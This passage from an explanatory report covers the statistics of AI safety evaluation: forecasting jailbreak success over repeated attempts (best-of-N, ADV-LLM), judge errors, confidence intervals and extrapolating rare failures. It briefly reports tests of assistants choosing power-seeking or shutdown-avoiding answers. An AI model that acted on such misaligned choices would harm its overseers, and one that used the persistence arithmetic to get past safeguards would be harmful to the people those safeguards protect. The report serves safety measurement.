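If the spread of p over prompts determines the curve, a tester can estimate the spread from a modest number of attempts and calculate the rest of the curve. Feng and colleagues do this with a method called SABER. In their experiments, p is the chance that one attempt at a request succeeds, where an attempt includes any random change to the wording. They assume that p varies across prompts according to a Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to pᵅ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹, and its average is α/(α + β).

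Near zero the density behaves like pᵅ⁻¹, which is the shape that produces a power law with b equal to α. Under this assumption, the chance that N attempts at a randomly chosen request all fail is a product of N fractions:

1 − ASR@N = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1).

Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones did. The fractions move closer to one because a request that has survived many attempts probably has a low p. For large N, the product leads to the scaling law

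ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]N⁻ᵅ.

For example, if α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average rate is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%, and the exact formula gives the following results.

| Attempts made | Requests with at least one harmful reply | Chance that the next attempt succeeds if all have failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 41% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 74% | 0.38% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 0.04% |

If every request instead had a p of 9%, more than 99.9% of them would have produced a harmful reply within 100 attempts.

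For large N, each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of requests still unbroken by 10⁻⁰·⁴, or about 0.4. If α were 0.1, the factor would be about 0.8, so success grows more slowly when α is smaller. A remark in Feng and colleagues' paper says the opposite, although their formulas are correct.

To use the scaling law, a tester makes n attempts at each request and finds the α and β that best fit the counts of harmful replies. The fit has to allow for chance in those counts. With the Beta distribution in the example, about 26% of requests would produce no harmful reply in 100 attempts. If the tester assumes that these requests never will, the forecast share of requests that produce a harmful reply within 1,000 attempts is about 74%, when the true figure is 89%.

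Feng and colleagues prefer a version called the anchored estimator, which starts from the success rate the tester has already measured at n attempts and uses only α from the fit:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)ᵅ.

In the example, 26.4% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts. Multiplying this by (100/1,000)⁰·⁴, or 0.398, leaves 10.5%, so the forecast is that 89.5% of requests will be broken within 1,000 attempts. The anchored version is simple and partly corrects for real rates that do not quite follow a Beta distribution.

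### How good are the forecasts?

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two judges. For each combination they made 10,000 attempts at each of the 159 requests, which gave them an accurate value of ASR@1000. They then drew 100 of the attempts at random for each request and forecast ASR@1000 from those alone. The forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for a baseline that treated the observed rates as the true rates.

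The largest error was 6.05 percentage points, for best-of-N against GPT-4.1-mini with one of the judges, where the forecast was 82.5% and the actual rate was 88.6%. Most of the other errors were also underestimates. A developer relying on the forecasts would tend to think a model slightly safer than it is, though the baseline underestimates the rate by much more.

The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker would need for a given success rate. Best-of-N took 484 attempts to succeed on 95% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B, by one judge's labels. The forecast from 200 attempts was 466. In the two other cases that Feng and colleagues list, the forecast was 382 attempts when the actual number was 320, and 197 when it was 223.

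Forecasts like these matter because the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called ADV-LLM had a higher ASR@1 than best-of-N, but best-of-N had overtaken it by N = 15. At 1,000 attempts, ADV-LLM had succeeded on 75% of requests and best-of-N on 93%, according to the same judge. Someone who tested each request only once would have wrongly concluded that ADV-LLM was the greater threat from a persistent user.

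The fitted distributions help explain the reversal. For ADV-LLM, α was 0.16 and β was 0.44, which puts many requests near a success rate of zero and many others near one. The fit implies a 27% success rate on the first attempt, but repeated attempts add little because the requests that succeed at all do so early. For best-of-N, α was 0.37 and β was 2.14. The implied first-attempt rate is only 15%, but the risk is spread over more requests, so repetition raises the success rate much more.

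Kazdan and colleagues independently developed a similar method. They also fit a Beta distribution to counts of successes, but they concentrate the attempts on the hardest prompts. Their forecasts were closer to the measured rates than those of earlier methods on data about harmful requests, math problems and programming contests.

Researchers found that the most common earlier method, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the measured success rates, often predicted success rates above 100%. Ordinary line fitting assumes that the points are independent and equally precise. Here the points all come from the same replies, and some are much noisier than others. The curve may also not follow a power law until N is larger than any value the tester has measured.

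SABER assumes that p follows a Beta distribution, which gives every request a p above zero, so its predicted ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows. But some requests might have a p of zero, for instance because a filter always catches them. If such requests make up a fraction π of the total, ASR@N can never exceed 1 − π. A hundred refusals of a request are too few to tell a p of zero from a p of 0.01%, even though that difference determines whether ASR@N levels off below 100% or keeps rising.

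The Beta assumption passed statistical checks in 9 of the 12 combinations. The forecasts for the other three were still fairly close, but they extended the data only tenfold, from 100 attempts to 1,000. Kazdan and colleagues note that with 10,000 attempts per problem they could not measure rates below about one in 10,000, so neither study can show what the spread of p looks like below that rate. Developers who want to forecast failures among millions of users have to extrapolate much further.

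### Attempts that affect one another

All these formulas treat the attempts at a request as independent draws with a fixed p. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who use the model's earlier replies to improve the next attempt. Such an attacker might succeed sooner than the formulas predict.

The outcomes of attempts can also be correlated, which usually makes repetition less effective. Suppose a filter is active on half of all days and reduces p to zero on those days, while p is 2% on the others. The average rate is 1%, and 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 63% chance of at least one success. If someone makes all 100 attempts on one randomly chosen day, the chance is only 43%, because half the time the filter is active and none of them can succeed. Spreading the attempts over many days would bring the chance closer to 63%.

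A company can also notice the repetition and stop it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judge models, left commercial models out of its tests partly because submitting harmful queries often led to account suspensions. One research team's experience doesn't measure how quickly companies act, but it suggests that an attacker might not get through 10,000 attempts on a public chatbot without interruption.

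Even a modest risk of suspension can make a large difference to requests with a low p. Suppose that each failed attempt carries a probability s of ending the user's access. The chance of getting a harmful reply before that happens is

p/(p + s − ps).

If s is 1%, a user has a 92% chance of success on a request with a p of 10%, but only a 9% chance on one with a p of 0.1%. Without suspensions, a user who tried the second request 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Suspensions therefore work best when the model already refuses almost every time. They are less useful against someone with many accounts, and useless against an attacker who runs an open model on their own computer.

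### Successes that exist only in the labels

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly labels 0.1% of its refusals as harmful. In 1,000 attempts at one request, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A tester would therefore report an ASR@1000 of about 63% for a safe model. With 10,000 attempts, the figure would be above 99.9%.

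A judge error rate that is negligible for ASR@1 can account for most of ASR@1000. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the success rate a judge is expected to report on a single attempt. If a share p of replies is harmful, and the judge flags a share t of harmful replies and a share f of harmless ones, the expected rate is tp + f(1 − p). Suppose p is 0.05%, t is 90% and f is 0.1%. The chance of at least one harmful reply in 1,000 attempts is 39%, but the chance that the judge reports at least one is 77%. For fewer than 1% of 10,000-attempt runs on a safe model to contain a false success, f would have to be about one in a million.

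Forecasting with SABER does not correct a judge's errors, because SABER predicts the judge's verdicts rather than an expert's. In the best-of-N test on Llama 3.1 8B, the two judges' results differed by ten points at 1,000 attempts, far more than SABER's typical error.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* examined real judge errors by having people label 6,642 replies from four open models under several kinds of attack. Other judge models then labeled the same replies, and on average they did only slightly better than chance. The people labeled only replies that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the easy cases, so the result does not mean that judges are guessing when they read an ordinary refusal. But flagged replies determine ASR@N, because a single flag among the N attempts counts as a success.

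A judge's false positives can change which attack looks strongest. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for them by multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people agreed were harmful. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before the correction and the lowest after it.

That correction can be too severe when a request produces many flagged replies. If precision is 20%, a single flagged reply has a 20% chance of being harmful. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten flagged replies to the same request is harmful is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The errors may not be independent, because a judge can misclassify the same kind of reply every time.

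*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses the more generous calculation, which estimates the chance that at least one flagged reply is actually harmful. The success rate dropped significantly in some settings, but repeated sampling still found far more harmful replies than a single attempt. Most successful runs contained several harmful replies, so their success did not depend on one doubtful label. Judge errors can therefore exaggerate the effect of repetition and change how attacks rank in a particular test, but they are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

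Both papers give reason to keep sampling after the first flagged reply. A person can also read the flagged replies, which takes less work than the number of attempts suggests, because at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 1,000 attempts at a request produce only about one wrongly flagged reply. Adding a second judge model is a weaker check, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong.

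## How many samples are needed, and across how many prompts?

A tester with a fixed number of replies must divide them between different prompts and repeats of the same prompt. Six hundred replies could come from 600 prompts sent once each, or from 20 prompts sent 30 times each. Using 600 prompts gives a much more precise estimate of the model's average rate of harmful replies, while using 20 gives far more information about each prompt. Either result needs a confidence interval, and the most familiar formula for one works badly when harmful replies are rare.

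### Intervals for one prompt

Suppose a tester sends one prompt 20 times and gets one harmful reply, so the observed rate p̂ is 5%. The textbook interval is p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), with z equal to 1.96. It assumes that p̂ follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the true rate p. In this example, the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, although a rate can't be negative.

Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the bell curve but works out its width from each candidate value of p instead of from p̂. It includes every p that lies within z standard errors of p̂, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving that condition for p gives the limits

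[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which gave the very wide limits for a single reply, does not need a bell curve. If x of the n replies were harmful, its upper limit is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, k)pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed over k from 0 to x.

The lower limit solves the same equation with k running from x to n.

| Harmful replies | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
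|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 1 of 20 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| 10 of 20 | 28.1% to 71.9% | 29.9% to 70.1% | 27.2% to 72.8% |

The three methods nearly agree when half the replies are harmful, so the choice matters mostly for rates near zero, where most safety results lie. Clopper–Pearson's intervals are wider because its coverage never falls below 95%. Wilson's coverage is close to 95% on average but can be lower for particular rates. With 100 replies and a true rate of 0.17%, Wilson's coverage is only 84%, because even one harmful reply produces an interval entirely above the true rate, which overstates the risk. Wilson's interval is a good default for describing a result, but a tester who wants to guarantee that a rate is below some limit should use Clopper–Pearson.

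### The argument over small evaluations

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) for tests with a large number of questions. The theorem implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept these intervals for tests with thousands of questions, but argue that researchers should stop using them for smaller tests, including the many specialized ones with only tens or hundreds of questions.

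Their evidence comes from simulated tests, for which they drew the true rate at random between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the data, also contained it less than 95% of the time in small tests. Wilson's interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior came close to 95%.

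Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook formula works well when its assumptions hold. But they argue that it is hard to tell in advance how many questions are enough, and that the better methods are just as easy to apply and do no worse on large tests.

Later papers qualify this argument more than they dispute it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) treats the normal approximation as adequate above about 100 questions, though it does not address Bowyer and colleagues. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also warns against the bootstrap on small tests, and offers software that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. But it finds that a Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same questions, of the kind Bowyer and colleagues recommend, performs worse beyond about 125 questions.

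No fixed number of replies makes the textbook formula reliable for safety tests, because the number of harmful replies matters more. If the true rate is 1%, a sample of 100 replies will contain no harmful ones 37% of the time, and the formula will then give an interval from 0% to 0%. Its coverage at that rate is about 63%, far below the 92.5% that Bowyer and colleagues found when averaging over all rates. The same problem occurs with 500 replies if the true rate is 0.2%. With three or fewer harmful replies out of 20 or more, the formula always gives either a negative lower limit or an interval of zero width. A common rule of thumb is to use it only with at least ten harmful replies and ten refusals.

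### When every reply is a refusal

If a model refuses all n times, the tester usually wants only an upper limit for p. The exact one-sided 95% limit is the value of p at which n refusals in a row would happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Refusals, with no harmful replies | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/n |
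|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Larsen originally recommended three samples, but a model that refuses all three times could still answer more often than it refuses. Ten refusals in ten samples are compatible with a model that answers a quarter of the time. These limits apply to one prompt under fixed settings. They also apply to the average answer rate over a large collection of prompts if the tester picks n of them at random and sends each one once.

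A tester can also use the rule to plan. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, the model must refuse 299 times in a row. But a model whose true rate is 0.5%, half the limit, would do this only 22% of the time. To allow for one harmful reply, the tester needs 473 replies. The test must therefore be much longer than the rule of three suggests if a model below the limit is usually to pass, unless the model's true rate is far below the limit.

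### Dividing a budget between prompts and repeats

When a test covers many prompts, the average rate varies for two reasons. Another set of prompts might have been easier or harder for the model to refuse, and the model might have replied differently to the same prompts. Miller separates the two. If the tester picks n prompts at random and sends each one K times, the variance of the estimated average rate is

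Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nK).

Var(p) measures how much the rate differs between prompts. E[p(1 − p)] is the average variance of a single reply's label for a fixed prompt. Repeated samples of the same prompt reduce only the second term, while additional prompts reduce both.

Suppose that p is 0 for 80% of possible prompts and 0.5 for the other 20%. The average rate is 10%. Var(p) is 0.2 × 0.5² − 0.1² = 0.04, and E[p(1 − p)] is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. A tester who can collect 600 replies could divide them among prompts in these ways.

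| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Standard error of the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 1.2 points |
| 60 | 10 | 2.7 points |
| 20 | 30 | 4.6 points |

The second term is 0.05/600 in every row because the total number of replies is the same. The first term grows thirtyfold from the top row to the bottom. With only 20 prompts, even an unlimited number of repeats would leave a standard error of 4.5 points.

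For a fixed number of replies, then, one sample per prompt gives the most precise average, assuming new prompts are easy to get. If an expert has to write each one and only 20 exist, sending each prompt 30 times instead of once reduces the standard error from 6.7 points to 4.6. Most of the gain comes from the first few repeats. In an example from Miller where p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two samples per prompt reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

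A tester may care only about the prompts in the set, for example because a company has agreed to block exactly those requests. The choice of prompts then adds no uncertainty, and the standard error is about 0.9 points for all three designs. Wang argues that this is rarely the aim, since most tests are meant to measure how a model handles requests outside the set.

Treating all the replies as independent is a serious mistake. In the example, it would give a standard error of 1.2 points for every design, which is almost four times too small for 20 prompts sent 30 times each. The Center for Countering Digital Hate sent ChatGPT 60 prompts 20 times each and found that 53% of the 1,200 responses were harmful. If the responses were independent, the 95% interval around that rate would be about three points either way. If ChatGPT always gave the same kind of response to a given prompt, the interval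 for prompts like those 60 would be about 13 points either way. The true margin lies between these two.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation between samples, partly because it also changes the per-prompt rates. Suppose each question has a one-token answer, and the chance of a given answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) turns every chance above one-half into 1 and every chance below it into 0. This removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4, which repeated sampling cannot reduce.

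### An average is not a verdict on each prompt

Of the three plans, the one with 600 prompts is the best for estimating the average and the worst for judging any one prompt. About 120 of its prompts have a p of 0.5, and the model will refuse about half of those on the only attempt. The tester will see about 540 refusals, and about one in nine will come from a prompt that the model answers half the time. The tester can't tell from the results which refusals came from those 60 prompts and which came from the 480 that the model always refuses. With ten samples per prompt, a prompt with a p of 0.5 has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing only refusals.

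Real models can also be safe on average but very risky on a few prompts. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, repeatedly sent 100 harmful prompts to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. It refused most of them more than 95% of the time, but the results implied a 90% probability that it would refuse at least one of them less than 2% of the time. One sample per prompt would probably have caught the model failing to refuse that prompt, but could not have shown whether it failed almost every time or only occasionally.

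A tester who wants both an average and a list of risky prompts doesn't have to repeat every prompt equally often. Kher and colleagues want to count the prompts that a model refuses more often than some threshold. They keep a Bayesian estimate for each prompt, update it after every reply, and choose the prompt whose next reply should be most informative. With a threshold of 95%, the method needed only slightly fewer replies on the harmful prompts than sending every prompt equally often, because it takes many samples to confirm a refusal rate that high, even for a prompt that the model always refuses. With thresholds of 80% or less, it needed 54–84% fewer replies.

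*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, uses a related approach that fits a statistical model to the results of the whole test. The model splits the variation into its sources and estimates how difficult each question is.

### Telling two models apart

Comparing two models takes more replies than measuring one, because both rates are uncertain. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. For rates p₁ and p₂ and separate sets of independent replies, the number needed from each model is roughly

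(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

This gives 432 replies per model to tell a rate of 5% from one of 10%. The table uses a common variant, which gives 435. The variant uses the combined rate to calculate how much the results would vary if both models had the same rate.

| Rates to tell apart | Replies needed from each model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 62 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
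| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

At low rates, detecting a doubling takes about five times as many replies if both rates are five times lower. A tester who sends a few dozen prompts can therefore detect only large differences. The Center for Countering Digital Hate measured rates of 52.5% for GPT-5 and 43.3% for GPT-4o. If those were the true rates, a test that sent 120 prompts to each model and treated the two sets of results as independent would detect the difference only about 30% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 460 prompts.

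Sending both models the same prompts makes the estimated difference between their rates more precise, because some prompts are riskier for both. If the set happens to contain many risky prompts, both rates rise, and much of that increase cancels out when the tester subtracts one from the other. With one reply per prompt, the variance of the difference falls by 2Cov(p₁, p₂)/n, where the covariance measures how far the two models' risks rise and fall together across prompts. Using the same prompts doesn't cancel the randomness in the replies, which are drawn separately for each model.

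Miller gives an example in which the scores for each question don't vary between runs, each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correlation between the models is 0.5. Miller says the variance falls by one-third, but by the formula it falls by half, from 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6 to 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. Because of this error, Miller estimates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, when the correct number is 727.

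We can use the prompts from the budget example to show how pairing helps in a safety test. Suppose model A answers the risky fifth of the prompts half the time, model B answers them a quarter of the time, and neither ever answers the other prompts. Averaged over all the prompts, model A's rate is 10% and model B's is 5%.

| Design | Prompts | Replies from each model |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each model, sent once | 432 per model | 432 |
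| Same prompts for both, sent once | 307 | 307 |
| Same prompts for both, sent ten times | 59 | 590 |

Pairing cuts the number of replies by more than a quarter. Adding repeats cuts the number of prompts much further but nearly doubles the replies, which may be worthwhile if good prompts are scarce. The last row is only a rough guide, because only about 12 of the 59 prompts would be risky, too few for the normal approximation to work well.

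Wang measured these gains on real tests of correctness. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models would have to differ by 11 percentage points to pass the usual significance test if the tester ignored the pairing, by 8 points with pairing, and by 2 to 4 points with pairing and repeated samples. Across many tests, Wang found that the standard error of a paired difference is often about the same as that of one model's score. If that held for the GPT-5 comparison, the standard error of the difference would be 4.6 points, and the nine-point gap would be on the border of statistical significance. Wang did not examine safety tests, however, so we would need the labels for each prompt to determine whether the gap is significant.

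### Prompts that are nearly the same

Miller's formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but test sets often contain groups of similar ones. Twenty-five rewordings of one request for ransomware do not provide as much information as 25 unrelated requests, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse most of the others. If prompts come in groups of m, the variance of the average is larger than for unrelated prompts by a factor called the design effect:

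1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. For example, 300 prompts might consist of 30 requests with ten wordings each. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and the 300 prompts give about as much information as 55 independent ones.

Repeated samples of one prompt are an extreme kind of near-duplicate, and the same formula applies to them. In the budget example, ρ is 0.04/0.09, or 0.44. Sending each prompt 30 times gives a design effect of about 14, so the 600 replies give about as much information as 43 independent ones.

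Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of drawing math problems from fewer templates, where each template produces many problems by changing details such as the numbers. A small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Intervals that ignored the grouping stayed about 13 points wide, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Coding tasks from the same software project were much less alike than math problems from the same template, with a ρ of about 0.03. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

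Clustered standard errors correct for the grouping by adding up how far the results in each group deviate together from the average. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error. But the correction needs a fair number of groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that it gave poor coverage on small tests, and Qiu found that resampling whole templates gave only 85% coverage with ten templates. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the interval to match, which brought coverage of the average score back to 93–98% when the problems came from few sources.

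None of these studies measured ρ for harmful prompts. A safety tester could estimate it by sending several wordings of each request, and should report the number of distinct requests as well as the number of prompts.

### Checking results before the test is over

Testers often look at the results as they come in and stop once the answer seems clear. This can save money, but it invalidates intervals designed for a fixed number of replies. Suppose a tester wants to show that p is below 3%. If the first 99 replies are all refusals, the exact upper limit is just under 3% and the tester stops. If one is harmful, the tester continues to 157 replies, where the limit is again below 3% if no more harmful replies have appeared. The test can continue to 208 replies if two are harmful, and to 257 if three are. A model with a true rate of exactly 3% has at most a 5% chance of passing each check, but about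 an 11% chance of passing at least one.

The simplest remedy is to decide in advance when to look at the results and to divide the 5% chance of error among the looks. With five planned looks, each can use a 99% limit, which keeps the total chance of error to at most 5%. After 300 refusals, the upper limit would be 1.5% instead of 1.0%.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each number of replies, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate, so the tester can check the results after every reply. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to let a tester stop as soon as a benchmark score is precise enough, and uses earlier models' results to help choose the questions. Kher and colleagues point out that this method does not deal with variation between replies to the same question.

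*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how models work internally, gives a simple construction. It allows an error of δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) at reply n, where δ is the total error. These amounts add up to δ over all n, however long the test continues. The interval after n replies is

p̂ ± √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)).

This version's interval is far too wide to be useful for rare harm. After 1,000 refusals, its upper limit on the harm rate is still 9.5%, compared with 0.3% for a test whose length the tester fixed in advance.

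A likelihood ratio works much better at low rates. Suppose the tester wants to rule out a p of 5% or more and expects the true rate to be about 1%. The ratio starts at 1. Each refusal multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each harmful reply multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The tester stops and declares the rate below 5% if the ratio ever reaches 20. When p is 5% or more, the ratio does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20.

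If there are no harmful replies, this test ends after 73 refusals, compared with 59 for a test of fixed length. If there is one harmful reply, it takes 112 refusals. The tester can check the results after every reply and abandon the test at any point without increasing the chance of wrongly passing the model.

Kher and colleagues note that their Bayesian posterior remains valid even though earlier replies determine which prompt they send next. The posterior depends only on the prior and the replies, so the reason for stopping does not affect it either. But this validity does not limit how often an unsafe model would pass. A developer with an optimistic prior could keep testing until the posterior looked good, and a regulator who did not share that prior would have little reason to accept the result. For a pass-or-fail decision between parties who distrust each other, a rule with a guaranteed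 error rate is easier to defend.

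## How can failures too rare for a small test be estimated?

If a model gives a harmful reply to one request in a million, a test of 1,000 samples has only about a 0.1% chance of including a harmful reply, but a billion comparable requests would produce about 1,000 of them. If the test finds none, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the rate of harmful replies, which would still allow three million in a billion requests.

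Researchers have developed different methods for estimating rare failures, depending on how the risk is spread over prompts. If every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful reply, the tester needs to measure that tiny chance for a given prompt. If one prompt in a million gets a harmful reply every time, the tester needs to predict how high the chance will go among untried prompts.

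### Forecasting the riskiest of many prompts

The highest probability of failure among a set of prompts tends to rise as the set grows, because a larger set is more likely to include a prompt that is unusually likely to cause a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this rise in a small test and extrapolate it to many more prompts.

They begin by estimating p, which they call the elicitation probability, for each test prompt. They convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p, and keep the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score is roughly the level that one prompt in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest is roughly the level that one in 100 reaches. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, they fit a straight line to these ten points:

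ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Among n prompts, the highest score should be near the level that a share 1/n of all prompts exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues get the straight line by assuming that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, for which ln S is nearly straight at high scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the highest values from many distributions approach one of three shapes, including the Gumbel.

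The straight line means that each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies ln p by the same factor. Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −6 to −4, so it is forecast to shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts.

| Number of prompts | Highest p among them |
|---|---|
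| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

Sending each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly produce only refusals, but the forecast implies that the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would get a harmful reply about once in 60 attempts. A developer can use the same line to estimate the share of prompts with p above some threshold, or the probability that at least one of n prompts, each sent once, will get a harmful reply.

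### How accurate were the forecasts?

In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated p from the model's token probabilities rather than estimating it by sampling. They computed the chance that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model and works even when the chance is extremely small. But a model can convey the same information in many other ways, so the result is only part of the probability of a harmful reply.

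In the main experiments, the researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

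These averages may make the method look worse than it is in practice, because the true values spanned tens of orders of magnitude and confusing 10⁻³⁰ with 10⁻³² has no practical importance. Larger tests also gave better forecasts. When 900 prompts were used to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real harm. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each reply contained a keyword from the dangerous instructions. Forecasts of the highest p were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, and they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50% in three-quarters of cases. However, the range of possible errors was narrower because a p large enough to detect in a few hundred samples cannot be extremely small.

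Jones and colleagues also tested whether an assistant would choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. They varied the system prompt and forecast the highest probability of the misaligned answer. Their average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A developer most needs a forecast when no system prompt in the small test has pushed that probability above 50%. In those cases, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, respectively.

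None of these experiments extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, describes calculating worst-case risks for millions of queries after testing a few thousand. Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of queries would require only slightly more extrapolation on their logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, twice as many as they tested, and the line could bend anywhere in that range.

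### When the forecast is too high or too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the causes of the forecast's errors. One is present even when the true tail is perfectly straight. The method assumes that one prompt in 1,001 exceeds the highest of 1,000 scores. The true fraction varies from sample to sample, and its average on the logarithmic scale of the fit is about one in 1,780. The method therefore usually overestimates how often prompts exceed the top score. The discrepancy is tiny for the tenth-highest score, so the line tilts and the forecast tends to be too high. This fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that only 34% of their forecasts of the highest p were too low.

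Curvature makes the forecast too high if scores climb more slowly than the line as prompts become rarer, and too low if they climb faster.

For safety, the most worrying error occurs when the test misses a whole kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including no such prompt, and the line will then describe only ordinary prompts. A deployment with 100,000 prompts would include about ten that use the trick. Fitting the line better would not help if the scores of ordinary prompts contain no information about the trick.

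*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, describes over-prediction as typical and as the safer kind of error. In the later paper, however, Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven open models on real users' prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. An offensive first word is a narrow measure of harm, but the result shows that even an eightfold extrapolation can be badly wrong.

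Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that the line fits better. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not seen in training. Training for predictability can also make a model less safe, so their main method blocks training signals that would raise a prompt's risk. Without this safeguard, the forecast improved but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

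### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

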